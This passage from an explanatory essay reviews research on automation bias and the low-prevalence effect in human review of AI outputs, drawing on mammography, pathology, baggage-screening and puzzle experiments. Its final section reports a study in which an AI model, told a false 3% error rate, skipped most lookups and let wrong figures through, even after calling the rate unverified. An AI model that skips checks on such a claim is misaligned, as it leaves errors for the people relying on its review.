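These figures probably overstate the effect of the suggestions themselves. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the radiologists' unaided performance was not measured. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, radiologists would have done worse on them anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the suggestions did not come from a real product and that the results do not carry over directly to practice. A commercial system might be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and its mistakes might be easier or harder to recognise.

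Later experiments had the same people read the same images with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of a set of scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on those scans. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from 30 readings, which is too few to conclude that experts are unaffected, especially since the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were affected.

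*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) shows why the unaided comparison matters. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, once without AI and twice with a commercial AI system. Gommers deliberately included many images on which the system did badly, giving a low score to a cancer or a high score to a healthy breast. The results below use the AUC, the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen cancer more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy image (0.5 for guessing).

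| Mammograms | AUC without AI | AUC with all AI results on screen |
|---|---|---|
| AI did well (102) | 0.899 | 0.970 |
| AI did badly (48) | 0.383 | 0.213 |
| All (150) | 0.800 | 0.829 |

Without AI, the radiologists already did worse than guessing on the 48 images that had misled the system. The cancers in these images evidently looked harmless to people too, and the healthy images looked suspicious. Most of the gap between 0.970 and 0.213 in the column with AI therefore existed without it, although the AI did make the radiologists significantly worse on those 48 images. Across all 150 images, the small improvement with AI was not statistically significant, but an ordinary set of mammograms would contain a smaller share of images that mislead the system.

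A wrong suggestion does damage partly because it affects where people look. In another of Gommers's experiments, 12 radiologists looked directly at 11.1% of the breast area without AI and 9.5% with it. With AI, they also spent longer on the region containing the abnormality. This is efficient if the AI has marked the right place, but can be dangerous if it has missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median catch rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI gave a false all-clear. Eye tracking showed that they also gave these cases less visual attention. Telling radiologists to be more sceptical may not help much if they never look at the part of the image that shows the AI is wrong.

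A good AI system can still bring a large overall benefit, even if its mistakes sometimes mislead the radiologists who use it. Gommers also summarises a large randomised trial in Sweden in which AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers without more false alarms and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The AI in that trial also determined which mammograms needed two readers, so the result does not isolate the effect of suggestions.

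RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* reports that Thomas Dratsch proposed reducing automation bias by showing how probable each of the AI's answers is, teaching radiologists how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. The mammography experiment did not test these proposals.

If the probabilities were reliable, a company could use them to decide which answers to pre-fill. With the numbers from the worked example, it would pre-fill an answer that is at least 74% likely to be correct and leave the form blank otherwise. Reviewers might then start to assume that every pre-filled answer is correct. If they corrected only 10% of the wrong answers instead of 30%, the break-even point would rise from 74% to 80%, so the company would have to keep measuring how often they correct wrong answers. It could also withhold every suggestion until the reviewer has chosen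 an answer.

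## Showing the AI's answer before or after the reviewer decides

Reviewers who see an AI's answer first often follow it when it is wrong, as many of the radiologists in the mammography experiment did. Hiding the answer until reviewers give their own lets them judge independently, but it takes longer, and some then keep their first answer even when the AI's is better.

### The two procedures

With advice first, there are two steps:

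1. The reviewer sees the item and the AI's answer together.
2. The reviewer makes a single, final decision.

Deciding first takes four:

1. The reviewer sees the item alone.
2. The reviewer records an answer and sometimes a confidence rating.
3. The screen reveals the AI's answer, with or without an explanation.
4. The reviewer keeps the first answer or changes it.

Psychologists call the longer procedure a judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs, used a strict version in which participants rated their confidence before and after the advice. They also had to select the features the AI had highlighted, which made it harder to skip the explanation.

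The order matters partly because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or opinion one sees. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) treats an AI's recommendation as an anchor. People start from it and adjust, which takes some effort, and they may stop too early if they are short of time. Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer avoid that anchor, but they can anchor on their own first answer instead.

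Showing the AI's answer first saves a step, and good advice can direct a reviewer to a fault they would have overlooked. If the reviewer decides first, the employer has a record of what they thought without help, and can count how often the AI's advice led them to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one. That record is only as reliable as the first answers. A reviewer with a strict quota could click anything to bring up the AI's answer and then copy it, just as they could if it had been shown first.

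### Measuring reliance

Rosbach and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. When answers are numbers like these, reliance is the share of the distance to the AI's estimate that a person moves:

reliance = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − own estimate)

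If an expert estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60%, and settles on 50%, the expert has moved 10 of a possible 20 points, so the reliance is 0.5. A value of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means the expert adopted it. The measure does not show whether the expert was right to move. Moving 10 points was right if the true figure is 50%, but the expert should not have moved at all if it is 40%.

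Research on forecasting calls the same ratio the weight of advice. It can take extreme values when the two estimates start close together. For example, someone who begins at 50, receives advice of 52 and ends at 55 has a reliance of 2.5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore left out cases where the gap was below five units and limited the ratio to between 0 and 1. Average reliance was then 0.41 on a personal AI and 0.44 on a human expert. Fitting a single weight to all the forecasts, which gives wide gaps more influence, produced 0.55 for both. Reliance figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers calculated them the same way.

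Most review decisions are yes or no, so reviewers can't move partway towards the AI's answer. For these decisions, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how often people switch to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it, separately for correct and incorrect advice. People who see the advice first have no earlier answer to compare, so their answers have to be compared with those of a control group working without the AI. If 60% of people working alone disagree with the AI about an item, but only 30% of those who see its answer do, the advice has halved the disagreement, which corresponds to a reliance of 0.5.

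### Ignoring good advice

People who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. If someone with a confidence of 3 had an even chance of switching, the chance would be about 37% at a confidence of 4 and 25% at 5. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so the pattern doesn't arise just because confident people had better answers.

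People can also make up their minds without recording a decision. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews had the most influence when people read them before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often did not revise their opinion. Negative summaries were more influential than positive ones, so an AI's warnings may influence people more than its reassurances.

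*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises research finding that people who have already made a judgement often discount advice that is far from it, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed. Discounting distant advice is sensible if the machine sometimes makes absurd mistakes, but harmful if the gap is wide because the reviewer has overlooked something important.

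The order may make little difference if the AI is good enough. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, in which the AI also wrote a synthesis of its own diagnosis and the clinician's, pointing out where they disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it came second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those using traditional resources scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90%, so there is no sign that clinicians improved on it in either order.

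### Less time for each bag

Two laboratory experiments on baggage screening tested time pressure by giving participants 4.5 seconds for some X-rays and 9 seconds for others. Some participants worked alone, while others had advice from a system of high or low reliability. The advice came before they inspected the bag in the first experiment, and after they inspected it but before their final decision in the second.

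In the experiment that showed the AI's advice before people decided, the shorter time limit lowered performance both with and without the system. In the experiment that showed the advice afterward, the shorter limit lowered performance only for people working alone. Late advice may have made up for some of what hurried people missed, and early advice may have led them to search less. The comparison is less certain because the researchers tested the two orders in separate experiments instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other. In both experiments, people using the system mostly did worse than the system alone.

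Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of each bag people looked at. The 45 novice participants uncovered each X-ray bit by bit with a mouse. In half of the trials, a red or green circle first showed whether an automated system had found a weapon. People with 5 seconds per bag detected guns and knives less well than people with 10, and they uncovered less of the bags that contained no weapon. The system was right 85% of the time, which was not accurate enough to help, and people did worse overall with it than without it.

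### Puzzles with a countdown

Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders in one experiment, using logic puzzles about sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules for choosing a medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It also gave a short reason. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine and 0.5 for the second-best.

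In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, either without a timer or with a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. The countdown turned red at zero, but people could keep working. "Overreliance" in the table is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people gave as their final answer.

| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
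| No AI, no timer | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Advice first, no timer | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Decision first, no timer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| No AI, timer | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first, timer | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Decision first, timer | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without a timer, it made no significant difference whether people saw the AI's advice before or after making their own decision. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle but copied significantly more of the AI's poor answers. Their average score was about the same, because most of the advice they followed was good.

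Over 1,000 puzzles, deciding first under time pressure would take almost four hours longer and prevent people from copying about 60 poor answers. Preventing each one would take roughly four minutes, which would be little time for a dangerous error in a clinical note but a lot for a wrong tag on a holiday photo.

However, people who decided first got another 20 seconds to consider the AI's answer. This longer time limit, rather than the order, may explain some of the extra time they took and perhaps some of their independence.

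Which step an employer shortens also matters. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues on the decision-first procedure, which found that giving people less time before their first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, but giving them less time to revise that answer usually made them rely on it less. A reviewer who has two seconds to reconsider will probably keep the first answer without using the AI's advice.

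An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on AI advice shown before people decided was not significantly higher in the timed blocks than in the untimed ones, apparently because people who had worked with a timer stayed fast without it. If reviewers do the same, relaxing a quota for a difficult batch may not slow them down straight away.

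Some people copied poor answers much more than others, and those who did so in the first half of a session tended to continue in the second. Another group in the main experiment saw the AI's advice before deciding on some puzzles and after deciding on others, in random order. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the heavier copiers in this group scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they decided first. The rest did about equally well either way and were faster with advice first. This exploratory analysis suggests that an employer could save time by having reviewers decide first only for the reviewers and items that need it. To identify those reviewers, the employer would have to test them on items where it knows the AI is wrong.

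Unlike most review work, the puzzles were new to everyone, and all the information was on the screen. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that participants in every group may have been thinking hard, which would leave less for the decision-first procedure to improve. The procedure could help more in a routine queue, where people answer from habit.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate tumour cells with and without AI advice. Some images had a ten-second countdown. The AI significantly improved the experts' overall performance, but in 38 of 560 evaluations (7%), wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate.

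Participants overturned their judgements about equally often with and without the countdown. When they did, their final estimates were an average of 27.8 percentage points from the true value with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Average reliance across the experiment was also higher with the countdown, at 0.55 compared with 0.49. A hospital that counted only overturned judgements would miss these effects of time pressure.

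The experts had made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's, so they had no fresh answer to defend. The delay also makes it harder to tell how much they relied on the AI. An expert who first estimated 40%, saw advice of 60% and ended at 50% might also have reached 50% by looking at the image again without advice. To measure the AI's influence, some experts would have to estimate the same images twice without advice. Ordinary variation between an expert's first and second estimates may also account for some of the 38 overturned judgements.

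*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an extended version of the study, found that experts relied more on the AI when they were more confident in their AI-assisted decisions. This can be consistent with the earlier finding that confident people switch less often, because the two studies measured confidence at different times. People who are sure before they see the advice have a reason to resist it. Confidence in the final decision may come from the AI's agreement, so it is poor evidence that a reviewer judged independently.

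### When hurrying people helps

Time pressure can improve results if it stops people from overriding a machine that is usually right. In an experiment Rice and Keller published in 2009, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. People under pressure followed it more and did at least as well as the aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) summarises that result and reports that the benefit was smaller when targets were easy to find.

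Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, varied the reliability of an automated aid in a simulated search for targets from a drone. Time pressure made people depend more on the aid regardless of its reliability, which improved their results when reliability was high and worsened them when it was low.

To see why, suppose a reviewer makes yes-or-no decisions, is right 80% of the time without the AI, and makes mistakes that are unrelated to the AI's. The middle row describes a reviewer who, when they disagree with the AI, accepts its advice 70% of the time if it is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong.

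| Reviewer's response to disagreement | Accuracy if the AI is right 95% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes an answer | 80% | 80% |
| Accepts 70% of good advice and 40% of bad | 92% | 80% |
| Always follows the AI | 95% | 70% |

Time pressure moves reviewers towards the bottom row of the table. With the better AI, this raises accuracy from 92% to 95%, because the reviewer and the AI disagree on 230 of every 1,000 items and the AI is correct on 190 of those. With the weaker AI, the same shift lowers accuracy by ten percentage points.

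Rice and Keller's argument therefore holds when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer and the reviewer can't tell its good advice from its bad well enough to make overriding it worthwhile. But a company in that position could get the same 95% accuracy without reviewers. If it keeps them to catch the AI's remaining mistakes, hurrying them defeats the purpose. The argument also assumes the AI's reliability stays the same. An AI that is right about 95% of familiar posts might do much worse on a new kind of scam, and reviewers who have learned to follow it would let its mistakes through.

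The two baggage experiments found no overall benefit from time pressure, even with a highly reliable system. Any gain from hurried people following the system did not outweigh the loss from their searching less.

### Revealing the answer in stages

In the experiment with nine Dutch radiologists described in the previous section, Gommers tested two versions of AI support for reading mammograms. Both immediately showed the AI's overall level of suspicion. One also showed marks on suspicious regions from the start, while the other hid them until the radiologist clicked a button. The AUC was 0.829 with the marks visible from the start and 0.830 with the marks on request, and reading took an average of 35 seconds either way. On images the AI got wrong, radiologists using the version with hidden marks again did significantly worse than they did without AI.

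This isn't evidence against deciding first, because the radiologists knew the AI's overall verdict from the start in both versions and never had to record their own answer. Seven of the nine preferred to have the marks on request, and three of those seven would have hidden the overall verdict too. Gommers notes that hiding both still needs testing.

Screening programmes have adopted versions of the decision-first procedure anyway. In the Capital Region of Denmark, radiologists are supposed to evaluate a mammogram themselves before considering the AI's marks. After the region introduced AI, cancer detection rose by 17% and false alarms fell by 32%. As in the Swedish trial, the region also used the AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers, so it is unclear how much the order contributed.

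Twelve German screening units used the AI as a safety net. If a radiologist decided not to recall a woman whose mammogram the AI had classified as suspicious, the software then showed what it had found. This saves time because reviewers need to look again only when they disagree with the AI, which would be at most 230 out of 1,000 items in the worked example with the better AI. However, the German software also labelled mammograms that it classified as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist who sees such a label before deciding has already received the AI's advice.

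Annotation projects have used the decision-first order to keep a model's answers from influencing their labels. In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), annotators at Duolingo, a language-learning company, judge what a short text implies about its speaker, such as that the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. The annotators see a model's output only after making their first judgement. Gao and colleagues chose this order because people's labels moved towards GPT-4's in the experiments described in the previous section.

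The model's answers were still useful at the later stage. In the project's original annotations, people were nearly always right when they applied a label, but for most labels they often found only about half of the texts that should have had it. Models found some of the texts people had missed, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" Showing the model's answer after the annotator decides may work particularly well for oversights like these, because an annotator who never noticed the clue has no considered opinion to give up.

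*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) went further and never showed annotators an AI verdict. Annotators compared two messages that an AI agent might send and marked whether each one leaked private information or left out something relevant. They had to submit their labels, their preferred message and a written explanation before they saw an AI-generated comparison. The comparison listed the information in each message without judging whether it was appropriate to share, and annotators could then revise their answers. This could help them notice details they had missed without giving them an answer to copy, although they could still miss any detail the AI left off the list.

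## Why reviewers miss rare faults

People searching for something that rarely appears often miss it when it does. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the fault rate. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial baggage images and varied how many contained a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

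### Stopping sooner and wanting more evidence

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading explanation in which searchers have two thresholds that shift when targets are rare. They decide sooner that there is nothing to find, and they need more evidence before calling something a target. A reviewer checking an AI's summary of a contract might skim the last few paragraphs, or notice an odd figure and assume it is right.

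Eye-tracking studies have found both kinds of failure, as Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recount in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. People often never looked directly at rare targets, and when they did look, they were likelier to dismiss a rare target than a common one. (Some misses in very fast tasks are just a wrong key press, as the section on shortcuts explained.)

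Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which 1% to 30% of displays contained a target and searches in which 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, the decision threshold, c, was 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large difference. Sensitivity, d′, did not reliably change. This doesn't show which of the two thresholds moved, because stopping a search early leaves fewer chances both to find the target and to raise a false alarm, which can also raise the measured c.

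The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Shifts were largest in the smallest studies, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Also, more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

Rejecting fewer items can be sensible when faults are rare (see the first section), but it means missing more of the faults. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 3 and reviews 10,000 items, of which 100 are faulty. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is c = ln(β*) ÷ d′, where β* is the likelihood ratio from the first section. The table compares that threshold with the one that would be best if half the items were faulty.

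| Threshold suited to | Faults missed | Sound items rejected | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault rate of 50% (c = 0) | 7 | 661 | 668 |
| A fault rate of 1% (c = 1.53) | 51 | 12 | 63 |

The stricter threshold removes nine-tenths of the mistakes but lets half the faults through. Wolfe's participants missed 30%, compared with this imaginary reviewer's 50%. If missing a fault is 99 times as bad as rejecting a sound item, the threshold in the top row is better, even at a fault rate of 1%.

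Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more when people learned after every display whether they had been right. With nearly all displays empty, this feedback mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find. People who review AI outputs seldom get such immediate feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. Without feedback, the opposite can happen when people sort things into categories. Levari and colleagues showed that people widen a category as its members become rarer. A moderator who sees fewer threats over time might start to count rude remarks as threats, which would produce false alarms instead of misses. In search tasks, withholding feedback has reduced or removed the bias towards "nothing there" but has not reliably reversed it.

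Dewis and colleagues instead propose that people miss rare targets because they get bored and think about something else. They had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for the others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses the rarity of the targets explained little more once mind wandering was taken into account. Dewis and colleagues still conclude that rarity probably has a direct effect as well.

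That caution is justified, because people reported mind wandering only after they had answered, so they could have blamed distraction for a mistake they had noticed. Dewis and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving no feedback, but in the tool search described earlier, people often noticed their own misses without any. Mind wandering also can't explain why people stop searching early when targets are rare, because it made them slower to answer that there was no target, whereas rarity made them faster.

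Early stopping can't explain misses when people watch a continuous stream, such as the running log of an AI agent, because there is no separate item to stop searching. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) attributes misses in this kind of search to the activation threshold, which is roughly how strongly something must resemble a target before it draws attention.

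### Each kind of fault has its own rarity

Regularly finding common faults may not keep a reviewer alert for rare ones. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues added common targets to a search for rare ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this did not help people find the rare targets. Their success depends on how often each particular target appears. Someone who corrects a clumsy sentence in every third AI draft may still overlook the invented court case that turns up once in a thousand.

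The most extreme figures come from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of luggage for 78 forbidden items. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) used the game's records to study items too rare for an ordinary laboratory experiment. The data covered about 200 million trials, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

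Mitroff and Biggs describe the relationship as logarithmic, meaning the catch rate drops by about the same amount each time an item becomes ten times rarer. Players had little at stake and may have been less familiar with what the rarest items looked like, so a professional might do better than 27%. But unfamiliarity is also part of the problem in real work, because people get little practice at recognising what they rarely see.

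The worst faults can therefore be much rarer than the overall fault rate suggests. Mitroff points out that about one mammogram in 100 or 200 shows cancer, but any given sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. One such sign, a distortion in the breast tissue's structure, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. Likewise, a company might find that 5% of its AI's answers contain a fault and conclude that its reviewers get plenty of practice, when almost all of those faults are formatting errors.

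### Cancers slipped into the normal workload

In a laboratory study of radiologists published in 2003, Gur and colleagues found that changing how common disease was did not change the readers' AUC. This early evidence seemed to support the idea that experts might not be prone to missing rare faults, since they know what is at stake and have years of practice with them.

But the AUC measures only how well people rank images by how suspicious they look, so it can't detect a shift in threshold that leads them to recall fewer patients. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with the disease rate in a way consistent with such a shift.

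Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms with invented patient details to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. Half of them showed cancer, but they were added so gradually that the cancer rate rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours.

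| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| In the clinic, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% |
| In the laboratory, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. Seven of those 15 were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The cancers were therefore visible, at least to a radiologist who expected to see many.

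The two settings differed in more than the cancer rate. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient would suffer from a mistake. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would make the extra misses there harder to explain without the low cancer rate. But recalling a patient had consequences only in the clinic, which may have made radiologists more hesitant to do it there.

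The rates give a threshold (c) of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, which fits the expected shift. But sensitivity (d′) was also lower in the clinic, at 1.37 compared with 1.79. If only the threshold had moved, the false-alarm rate in the clinic would have fallen to about 10%, not 20%. Perhaps the radiologists searched less thoroughly there or were interrupted more often. The difference in sensitivity may also be due to chance, because there were only 50 healthy cases, each read once in the clinic.

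Evans and colleagues had to compare a clinic with a laboratory because the ideal experiment is impossible. Radiologists would notice if half their real patients had cancer, and reading thousands of healthy cases in a laboratory would take too long. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues provides some support from more controlled studies, which did not show that professionals' thresholds shifted significantly less than novices'.

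### Rarity and tiredness

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Psychologists have since found the same decline in many laboratory tasks, and European rules limit how long baggage screeners may watch the screen without a break. A tired reviewer gets worse during a session and needs a rest. But even a rested reviewer who expects few faults may miss them from the start, and that problem calls for a different remedy.

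Results from laboratory tests of tiredness may not apply to review work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in these tests usually watch for brief signals, which they miss if they look away for a moment. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, and a draft or an approval prompt also stays there until the reviewer is done with it.

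Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested for tiredness in a randomised trial covering 1,194,147 women at 46 English breast screening centres. Two people read each woman's mammograms, in batches of about 35. If both readers work in the same order and their attention fades, both will be at their worst on the same women at the end of the batch. In half of the batches, the second reader therefore worked in the opposite order, so that at least one reader would be fresh for every woman.

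| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

Reversing the order made no significant difference to any of these. The trial was large enough to rule out more than about four extra cancers detected per 10,000 women. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have masked an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that prevented this.

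The reversal had no decline in detection to correct, because individual readers were as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first. However, the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the 40th case.

Because many readers went through several batches without a break, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) could follow them over as many as 200 cases in a row in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. The average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the recall rate from 4.7% to 3.2%. The share of cancers caught did not fall, even when the researchers included cancers found within the next three years.

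Rarity also leads readers to look for less time and recall fewer women, and the researchers suggest that the explanation is similar. British readers recall women so readily that a slightly stricter threshold may mainly spare healthy women from recall. In an observational study of 148 Norwegian radiologists, false alarms also fell over the first 100 cases of a session, but cancer detection fell slightly too, by 0.2 per 1,000 women. A stricter threshold leads to more missed cancers where readers are already reluctant to recall women.

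Cancers were equally rare in both arms of the trial, so these results do not show that rarity is harmless. They do suggest that readers would not have found more cancers if they had taken more frequent breaks. However, the readers chose their own pace and breaks, unlike a moderator with 19 seconds per post. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, performance declined over time mainly when bags came quickly.

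### Adding faults to the queue

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Showing each display in two halves didn't help either. Recording people on video made them find more targets overall, but the gap between how often they found common and rare targets stayed just as large.

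Short bursts of practice have worked better. Of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It interrupted the search with a block of displays in which targets were common and people received feedback. The benefit lasted after the block ended, but the bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they lowered people's threshold for reporting a target.

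Becker and colleagues compared such bursts with planted targets scattered through the queue. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. They also saw 50 extra displays with feedback, either in one block or mixed in with the rest. Both versions improved the catch rate on the ordinary displays by similar amounts. False alarms stayed very low, but the task produced hardly any to begin with, so it was a weak test of whether the method would increase them in harder work.

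Later experiments used two targets, a T and an O, and varied how often each appeared in the planted displays. People improved most on the target planted more often, and not at all on one that was never planted. In the fourth experiment, the average catch rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. It rose by 8.4 percentage points for the commonly planted target and by a non-significant 3 points for the other. Eye tracking showed that this difference arose because the planted targets had taught people where to look, and they looked first at shapes resembling the more common one.

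Planting faults in a review queue should therefore help reviewers find faults like the planted ones, but perhaps not a kind that nobody thought to plant. It can also take a lot of extra work. In the first experiment, the scattered version raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Raising the fault rate in a queue of 1,000 AI outputs from 1% to 25% would mean adding 320 faulty ones. Smaller numbers might help, but these experiments don't show how few would be enough. Chen and Howe found that inserting test images gave no gain in sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

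Employers could also give reviewers false feedback about their performance. Schwark and colleagues told people they had missed targets in some displays that were actually empty, and those people then found more of the real targets. Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in a mammogram task, which lowered people's thresholds so much that the usual effect reversed. These results support the idea that expectations drive the effect, but reviewers would stop trusting a company once they found out it had lied to them about their work.

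### Asking for the most suspicious part

Changing the question people are asked can remove the low-prevalence effect, at least for a while. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people picked the element that looked most like a target in every display, including those without a target, instead of saying whether a target was present. Three experiments with about 40 adults each found no measurable low-prevalence effect with this method.

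But people now pick something in every display, so someone still has to decide whether each pick is a real target. Gillies and Kosovicheva had people pick the element most similar to the target and then judge whether it was one. The low-prevalence effect came back in that second decision. Having to pick an element makes people search, but it doesn't change how much evidence they want before calling something a target.

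The method may be more useful for written AI outputs, where the second step doesn't have to rely on judgement. A reviewer could pick the figure in a report that they were least sure of, then look it up in the source. This would check one figure in every report, however rare errors were, but it would miss any fault that didn't look suspicious. The experiments used letters and shapes, so they can't show how well people would choose which figure to check.

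### Sorting the queue

Software could also put the most suspicious items in a separate queue, where faults are more common. The evidence for this is indirect. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more when the fault rates differed more, so even a partial increase in the fault rate should help.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, and software picks out 500 that include 80 of the faulty ones. The fault rate is then 16% in this small queue and 0.2% in the large queue of 9,500 remaining outputs. The catch rates below are invented, but they follow the pattern of the experiments.

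| Queue | Fault rate | Catch rate | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted, 10,000 items | 1% | 70% | 70 |
| Suspicious, 500 items | 16% | 85% | 68 |
| Everything else, 9,500 items | 0.2% | 50% | 10 |

Reading both sorted queues catches 78 faults instead of 70, a modest gain. The larger benefit is that reading only the 500 suspicious items catches nearly as many faults as reading all 10,000 items unsorted. But the 20 faults the software failed to flag are now in the large queue, where reviewers are least likely to find them. Labelling that queue "low risk" could make this worse by leading reviewers to expect no faults.

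### Told that drafts are reliable

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested how a misleading claim about reliability affects reviewers, using AI models rather than people. In each trial, Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked a one-page brief containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings. It could look up the correct figures one at a time. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each error that got through as 10 hours lost.

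In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. The model reviewed the same 40 drafts after being told either this rate or a false one of 3%. With the false rate, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and it made none in 29 of the 40 reviews. Wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs, compared with none when the model was told the true rate.

The model mostly followed the arithmetic in its instructions. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, while the claimed error rate of 3% implied an expected loss of only 18 minutes from not checking. At the true rate of 30%, the expected loss was 180 minutes. Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the false claim reduced how much it checked but not how well it judged what it found. Telling the model to treat the claim as unverified barely helped. In 26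 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

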